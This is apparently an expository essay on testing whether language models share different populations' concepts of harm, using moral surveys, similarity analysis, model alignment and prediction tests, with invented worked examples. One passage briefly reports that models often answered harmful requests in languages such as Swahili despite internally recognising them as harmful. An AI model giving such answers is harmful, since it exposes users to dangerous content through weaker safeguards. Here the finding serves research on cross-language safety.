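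This avoids treating one side of a dispute as correct, but the results depend heavily on what counts as consensus. If annotators treat the burial as a matter of consensus among people who think the dead cannot be harmed, the villagers' answer counts as a mistake. If they treat it as a matter of pluralism, the right answer is a neutral one that neither community would give. A model trained to pass the test would learn how to talk about burial without necessarily learning anything about whether an improper burial harms anyone.

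To show the need for their approach, Chen and colleagues asked a Gemini model to play people from ten national backgrounds and judge 500 answers. The Arab and German characters, for example, agreed on less than 70% of the answers, but no Arabs or Germans took part in this step. Earlier models estimated the morals of 48 countries badly, so disagreement between simulated people is weak evidence of how much real people disagree.

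### A narrow concept, different weights or trained manners?

Suppose a model tells a villager that skipping the burial rites would be fine. The model's concept of harm may exclude the dead. Or the concept may include them, but the model may give harming them little weight compared with the cost of the funeral. Or the model may have learned much about the villagers' view but answer differently because developers trained it to respond in a certain way. A survey that records only the answer cannot distinguish these explanations.

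Asking a model to answer as someone else can help separate the information it has about people's values from the answers it usually gives. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2025) cites an earlier finding that this kind of prompt reduced cultural bias for about 71–81% of 107 countries. For those countries, the models had information about people's values that their usual answers didn't reflect, so missing information can't fully explain the bias. The finding doesn't show that the models share the concepts behind those values, because a model can predict a view without sharing the concept behind it.

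Zewail's team also asked models to answer as other people, and the models still made large errors. This counts against the idea that the models had learned the right answers but didn't give them when answering as themselves, unless chatbot training also distorted their estimates of other people's answers. Atari suspects that both the training data and the later training that makes chatbots polite and safe contribute to the errors. But the questionnaire doesn't ask which events are harmful, so errors on care or purity are about how much weight people give these concerns. They don't show that the models have a narrower concept of harm.

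Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces the relations between people's answers. Suppose half the villagers give 9 out of 10 to both "skipping burial rites is wrong" and "disobeying one's parents is wrong", and the other half give 1 to both. The average for each statement is 5. A model that answered 9 and 1 half the time, and 1 and 9 the other half, would match both averages but reverse the relation between the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) introduces a measure of such mismatches, called self-correlation distance. Using World Values Survey questions in three languages and five countries, the paper shows that models can agree closely with people on average without reproducing the relations between their answers.

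A mismatch of this kind is harder to explain by weighting alone. If a model had the villagers' concepts and only gave burial less weight, its answers about burial should be lower but still rise and fall with its answers about obedience. The model may organise moral questions differently, or it may draw each answer at random from a range of opinions, in which case its answers need not reflect one person's point of view.

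Jain and Chopra tested two models, Magistral and Sarvam-m, that are versions of the same Mistral model. Sarvam-m gave its better answers in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Differences in later training therefore seem to have changed how well the models answered in each language, though the experiment measured the quality of the advice rather than the values it expressed.

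Comparing models with and without training on human preferences is difficult on moral surveys, because models without it often don't answer in the required format. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) left them out for that reason. Labat and colleagues included both kinds and suggest that the training may affect answers to some questions much more than others. That would also fit the strictness about civic rules that Vicario and colleagues observed, since a chatbot trained not to condone cheating will probably condemn it in any language, whatever speakers of that language think of it.

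The best evidence about harmful requests comes from models' internal representations. In languages such as Swahili, models often answered harmful requests that could be told apart from harmless ones using these representations, so at least part of the failure was in refusing the requests, not in recognizing them as harmful.

None of these results establishes that models have a narrow concept of harm, but most of the surveys were not designed to detect one. They ask whether an act is justified or how much a principle matters. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) describes the Moral Foundations Vignettes as asking people to rate the severity of particular violations, but even these ratings do not separate how wrong an act is from what it does to a victim. A model and a villager could both rate a missed burial as seriously wrong, the model because the family broke a promise and the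 villager because the dead man suffers.

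## How could a learned concept of harm be tested across populations?

To test whether a model and a population share a concept of harm, researchers could find out which events each treats as alike, then check whether those events have anything in common besides the label. This would be a better test than comparing ratings of how wrong an act is, since matching ratings don't show that the concept is shared. Researchers have already used many of the necessary methods, mostly on other subjects, but combining them to study harm remains a proposal.

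### Collecting cases in each language

Researchers often start by translating a list of English words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated an English dictionary of moral words into five languages, then back into English. The average similarity in meaning between the original and back-translated words was 0.81 for Hindi but only 0.68 for Arabic, where 1 means the same meaning. Even a perfect translation would include only the words that someone had thought important in English.

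Asking people for examples of harm raises a similar problem, because the researcher has to choose a word for it. *The correlation between nativelike selection and prototypicality* (2024) sorted uses of the English "harm", the Japanese *kizutsukeru* and two Chinese words, *shang* and *shanghai*. One group of uses concerned slight or gradual loss of function, as when a food colouring harms someone's health. The other included wounds, hurt feelings and damaged interests. The first group made up about 55% of the uses of "harm", *kizutsukeru* and *shang*, but a significantly smaller share of the uses of *shanghai*. A researcher who asked Chinese speakers for examples of *shanghai* might therefore collect fewer cases of gradual loss of function and mistake the effect of the word for a cultural difference.

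To reduce this risk, interviewers would use several local words, plus a paraphrase built from Wierzbicka's simple meanings, such as "something bad happened to someone because someone else did something". They would also collect accounts of harmless events on the same subjects, such as a proper burial or a doctor setting a broken arm. Otherwise a model could separate the harmful cases from the rest by topic.

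To compare judgments across populations, researchers need people in each population to judge the same cases, so some translation is unavoidable. But each population would supply an equal share of the cases, and translators would translate only descriptions of events, not anyone's judgments of them. Wu and Piper used a similar design for their story summaries.

### Judging which cases are alike

Twelve cases from each of five populations would make 60 cases and 1,770 pairs. Each participant would judge only a sample. One simple method is to show people three items and ask which is the odd one out. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that used 4.7 million such judgments of 1,854 objects to compare people with two AI models.

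With harm, the wording of the question matters. People shown a broken arm, a doctor setting an arm and a leaked diary may group the first two because both involve arms. Interviewers would therefore ask which case differs most in what it did to the person. They would also ask who, if anyone, was left worse off, and how. The answers would show whether a villager thinks the unburied man suffers or only that his family broke a promise.

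Similarity judgments avoid one problem that measurement invariance tests look for, which is that groups can use the same rating scale differently. If townspeople rate every pair higher than villagers do, that doesn't change how they rank the pairs. A badly translated case would still distort the results.

### Training a model on each population's text

Researchers could test whether different populations' writing leads to the same concept of harm by training a separate model on each population's text. Mukherjee and colleagues have shown how to match such models in design, training and amount of text. But they trained only one model for each combination of English and another language, so they could not measure how much chance affected the results for each combination. A test of harm would need several models per population to measure this.

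Prompting one existing model takes much less work. Mohammadi and Bagheri use a model to score how justifiable various acts are considered in each country, then check whether the scores group countries into the same clusters as surveys do. This tests what the model has learned about different countries, but it may have learned that from outsiders. For example, a model could have learned the hill villagers' views on burial from what townspeople wrote.

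### Comparing similarity tables

The next step is representational similarity analysis, which compares two groups or models by how they rank pairs of items from most to least similar. In this invented example, people rate how different two cases are from 0 to 10, and the model's difference is the distance between the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent them.

| Pair of cases | Villagers | Townspeople | Model trained on villagers' text |
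|---|---|---|---|
| Broken arm and public insult | 7 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Broken arm and missed burial rites | 3 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Broken arm and leaked diary | 8 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Public insult and missed burial rites | 6 | 8 | 0.48 |
| Public insult and leaked diary | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Missed burial rites and leaked diary | 5 | 7 | 0.51 |

The scales differ, so researchers rank the pairs in each column from most to least alike and calculate Spearman's correlation between the ranks:

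ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The villagers' ranking and their model's ranking differ on only two pairs, by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The same model's ranking has a correlation of −0.09 with the townspeople's.

Without the burial, the villagers and the townspeople rank the remaining three pairs in the same order, but including it brings the correlation between them down to −0.03. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis leaving out one case at a time, then one type of case at a time, to find out where a disagreement comes from.

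Six pairs are far too few for a real test. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which a program had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to concepts it already knew. It chose correctly about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Researchers have used similarity analysis to compare people with language models. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) applied it to ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to sentences that included idioms, sarcasm and slang.

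For harm, we would need to compare people with people, models with models, and each model with its own population and the others. Suppose the villagers' and townspeople's models correlated at 0.9, but the villagers and townspeople themselves correlated at only 0.4. The models would then agree for some reason that their populations do not share, such as similar training. Wu and Piper made this kind of comparison between pairs of human morals and pairs of model morals, adjusting for text length.

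The pairs in a table are not independent, because one strange case among 60 affects 59 pairs. An ordinary significance test would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Researchers can instead measure chance agreement by shuffling the names of the cases in one table, as Gröger and colleagues did with captions.

### Correcting for noise

Random errors in either table lower the correlation between them. To estimate how much, researchers first measure each table's reliability, the correlation they would expect if they repeated the study with new participants from the same population. They then calculate

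corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability A × reliability B).

Suppose the villagers' table has a reliability of 0.80, the townspeople's has a reliability of 0.70, and the observed correlation between them is 0.56. Dividing 0.56 by the square root of 0.80 × 0.70 gives a correlation, corrected for noise, of about 0.75. The two communities are therefore more alike than the observed correlation indicates, but noise doesn't explain all of the difference between them.

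Researchers can estimate reliability by dividing a population's participants into two random halves and comparing the halves. The study of figurative language did this and treated the agreement between halves as an upper bound for agreement between people and models. But each half's table is noisier than the full one because it draws on half as many participants. If r is the correlation between halves, the usual estimate of the full table's reliability is 2r / (1 + r). Halves that correlate at 0.67 and 0.54 give the reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 in the example. If researchers used 0.67 and 0.54 in the correction instead, they would get 0.93 and conclude that the communities hardly differ.

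The correction deals only with random errors. If a translator makes the missed burial sound like a short delay, every reader gets the same misleading description, so the table can still be reliable.

Comparing random halves of a population can hide disagreement within it, because each half contains roughly the same mix of opinions. Researchers would also need to compare old with young, rich with poor, and one religion with another. In Haidt's interviews, social class mattered more than city, so a difference between two populations means little unless it is larger than the differences within them.

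### Rotating one model onto another

Similarity tables show whether two models organise cases alike, but not where a case from one model would fall in the other. To find that out, researchers can rotate one model's space to match the other's. If A and B are tables of the two models' numbers for the same words, researchers look for the rotation W that makes AW as close as possible to B. This method, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, also allows reflection but not stretching, so it preserves the distances and angles within each model.

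Suppose the villagers' model represents "hand" as (1, 0) and "river" as (0, 2), while the townspeople's model represents them as (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Rotating the villagers' vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise makes both words match. The villagers' model represents "burial" as (3, 1), which the same rotation moves to (−1, 3). If the townspeople's model has "burial" at (2, 2), the models represent burial differently, even though their representations of "hand" and "river" match. This comparison is informative only if "burial" was not used to find the rotation.

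Mukherjee and colleagues tested their models on separate words for this reason. They also included 100 common physical words, such as names of body parts, as a control to help distinguish a cultural effect from a general one. Adding a second language changed where the models placed these words at least as much as it changed where they placed concepts such as family, food and religion (the average changes beyond chance were 0.48 and 0.39, respectively). So the second language seems to have changed the models' representations in general, not only those of culturally sensitive concepts.

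To apply this to harm, researchers would find the rotation using words such as "hand" and "river", then use it to carry a harm direction from the villagers' model into the townspeople's. The direction might correctly classify the townspeople's injuries but not their insults. Using moral words to find the rotation would be a mistake, because it would force a match between the concepts being tested. More flexible transformations carry a similar risk, since they can create a match that didn't exist between the original models.

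### What cross-language studies of words have found

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word representations trained on each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the word's own translation in the other, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. For example, the English "beautiful" is close to "colourful" and "love", but the French *beau* is much less close to the French words for these, which lowers the score for that pair.

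Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives had the highest scores, from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. Even two sets of representations trained on different English texts had an average agreement of only 0.53, so these scores are less bad than they look.

"Week" scored higher than "water", even though the seven-day week is a convention and water is the same substance everywhere. Thompson and colleagues think that time and number words scored high because they belong to tightly organised systems. Harm's score, whether high or low, would therefore be weak evidence about whether harm is real.

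Languages whose speakers had similar customs also had more similar word meanings, even after controlling for geography and language history. This suggests that the differences in meaning were not just noise. But the text-based similarity scores correlated only modestly (0.33) with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations were, which is one reason to collect people's similarity judgments as well as text.

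Molly Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings varied less between 35 languages than abstract ones did, whereas Thompson's team found no significant relationship between concreteness and variation. Molly Lewis and her colleagues think the results differ because they sampled 10,000 words and compared all pairs, not just near neighbours.

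They also found that languages were more similar in how words relate within a cluster, such as foods or body parts, than in how the clusters relate to each other. Populations could therefore share concepts of injury and theft without sharing the broad concept of harm that connects them.

The same team analysed English essays by 38,500 learners with different first languages. Essays were more alike when their writers shared a first language, even though everyone wrote on the same set of topics. A similar study of harm could avoid translation, but it would include only people who had studied English, and their schooling might have changed their views.

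In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson and colleagues examined which emotions share a word in 2,474 languages, as when one word covers both grief and regret. The patterns varied widely and were more similar in language families that were geographically closer. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. Researchers could use the same method to find how often languages have one word for injury, damage, insult and injustice. Populations might share a broad contrast between good and bad effects on a person but group particular harms very differently.

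### Controls with known answers

A test of harm is hard to trust unless it gives the right results for concepts we already understand. Four would be especially useful:

- **Water** is a physical kind. A sound test should find that models track it even when its associations vary between languages.
- **Dragons** are fictional, so the test should not treat agreement about them as evidence that they exist.
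- **Felony** is a legal category. Changing the law can change which acts are felonies without changing what those acts do to anyone. England abolished the category in 1967, but the crimes remained just as injurious.
- **A grue-like version of harm** should fit the training labels but fail elsewhere.

The original grarm can't be used for this test before 2030, because its definition depends on that date. Researchers could instead train on four populations, leave out a fifth, and redefine "grarm" to cover harmful events in the first four and harmless events in the fifth. Every label from the first four populations fits both concepts, so any measure that uses only those populations will give grarm the same score as harm. In the fifth, grarm includes drinking a cup of tea and excludes breaking an arm. Researchers could relabel the cases and rerun the analysis to find out which of their measures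 distinguish the two concepts, and they wouldn't need to train a new model.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest another control that uses models trained on matched pairs of pictures and text. The models' representations should agree closely, so a method that finds little agreement between them is probably flawed.

### What each explanation predicts

The four possible accounts of a model's concept of harm make different predictions, which researchers should write down before they see the results.

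| The concept tracks | Populations should agree | The classification should change with | In a new population, it should work | It should predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real feature, such as bodily damage | When they know the same facts | The damage, not opinions about it | Without local opinions or rules | Physical effects |
| A response-dependent feature | When they respond alike | People's responses | Once the model knows how people there respond | Distress and social reactions |
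| An institutional category | When they have similar rules | The rules | Once the model knows the rules | Punishment or exclusion |
| An artefact of the data | Less than their models do | Wording or the mix of training text | Only where the text is similar | Little beyond what wording predicts |

Agreement alone cannot distinguish these accounts. Researchers could learn more by changing one fact at a time. They could rewrite the broken-arm story so that the arm is unhurt but onlookers are still outraged. They could rewrite the burial story so that the village has dropped its rule but people believe the same things about the dead. If only the first change affects how a model classifies the story, the model treats injury differently from obedience to rules. The researchers would have to state the new facts plainly, because a model might otherwise treat the outrage as evidence that someone was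 hurt.

If a concept of harm is response-dependent, researchers also need to check whether it depends on the victim's response or the judge's. They could describe an insult that humiliates a townsperson, including how she felt, and ask both villagers and townspeople whether it harmed her. If both groups say it did, the harm seems to depend on the victim's response. If the villagers disagree despite knowing how she felt, it may depend on the judge's.

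### Can the concept handle new cases?

If a learned concept of harm tracks a real feature, it should also identify harm in cases unlike those it was learned from. Researchers could train a harm direction on labelled examples of wounds, thefts and insults, leave out every poisoning, and test whether the direction detects poisonings. They would have to describe the poisonings without alarming words, because otherwise the direction might detect the vocabulary rather than the harm. Medical records would be a better check on the results than more people's opinions.

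A harder test is to leave out a population, which can mean leaving out only its labels or its text as well. The harm direction that worked in 23 languages was derived from labels in only ten of them, but the models' training data included text in the others. To leave out the villagers completely, researchers would train a model on other populations' writing and translate the villagers' cases into a language from that training data.

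If the model correctly classed the villagers' injuries but not their insults, the researchers could give it more information in stages. They might first describe what humiliates the villagers, then explain the village's rules. If the model's mistakes disappeared after the first stage, it was probably missing facts about how victims respond. If they disappeared only after the second, the rules probably mattered more. The villagers' answers would be the standard for insults, so this part of the test would measure agreement with the villagers rather than accuracy about harm.

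Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing species as well as cultures. They describe a study in which people and macaques saw the same 92 pictures, and their brain activity grouped the pictures in partly similar ways. A comparison for harm might examine how chimpanzees react to injured companions. We could learn something from it about injury and perhaps loss of rank, but not about harms involving diaries or burial rites.

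### Can it predict effects it did not learn from?

Researchers could follow people for several months after many kinds of events and record injuries, sleep, earnings, distress and retaliation. A model trained without these records as labels would score each event from its description alone. The researchers would then compare its harm scores with how strongly people condemned each event. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of victims who needed medical treatment.

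| | Low harm score | High harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly condemned events | 5% | 30% |
| Strongly condemned events | 7% | 33% |

A high harm score raises the percentage by about 25 points, while strong condemnation raises it by only two or three. The score therefore contains information about injury that condemnation does not. If condemnation had accounted for nearly all of the increase, the model might have learned only what people disapprove of.

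This would still not show that harm is one thing. Researchers could calculate separate scores for injury, theft and humiliation, then test whether adding an overall harm score improved the predictions. If it didn't, the overall concept might be a convenient name for three separate patterns. If the overall score helped predict the effects of a fourth kind of event, such as abandonment, that would be better evidence that the patterns have something in common.

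Injury is the easiest effect to interpret, provided that researchers examine people directly instead of counting hospital visits, which also depend on money, distance and trust in doctors. Distress and retaliation are harder to interpret because they can result from a belief that someone caused harm. For example, a sick man's relatives may attack a woman who cursed him, even though the curse did not make him sick.

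Some harms may leave no effects to predict. If someone posts a woman's diary, but she never finds out and nobody treats her differently, her later records could look the same as if no one had posted it. Follow-up would then not show whether she was harmed.

### Contact, scarce text and who speaks for a population

Researchers could compare pairs of populations with different amounts of contact to test whether they agree about a harm only because one borrowed the idea from the other. If agreement about burial were high only where the same missionaries had worked, borrowing would be the likely explanation. Borrowing would be less plausible for broken bones if agreement stayed high regardless of contact, though shared human biology could still explain that agreement.

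Many populations have too little written text to train a model. Thompson and colleagues excluded languages whose Wikipedias did not meet their standards. Mukherjee and colleagues used a collection of about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each language, and some of these collections came partly from film and television subtitles. Subtitles may be translations of foreign scripts, so they can add text without adding much evidence about the people who speak the language. For small populations, researchers might do better to compare people's judgments directly and then see which existing models match them. They could also transcribe local conversations, if the speakers agreed.

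Even a large amount of text does not represent everyone who speaks a language. The people who write most may be richer, younger or more urban than their neighbours. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against treating a difference linked to a training language as a property of its cultures or speakers. If village elders chose all the test cases, they might include disrespect towards elders but leave out beatings of young wives. Researchers would need to collect cases separately from groups with different amounts of power and analyse each group's answers separately.

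The people with the least power may know the most about a harm. In a slave society, slave owners might write nearly all the surviving text and describe whippings as mild correction. A model trained on that text could match the owners' judgments closely and still be wrong about what a whipping does to the person whipped.
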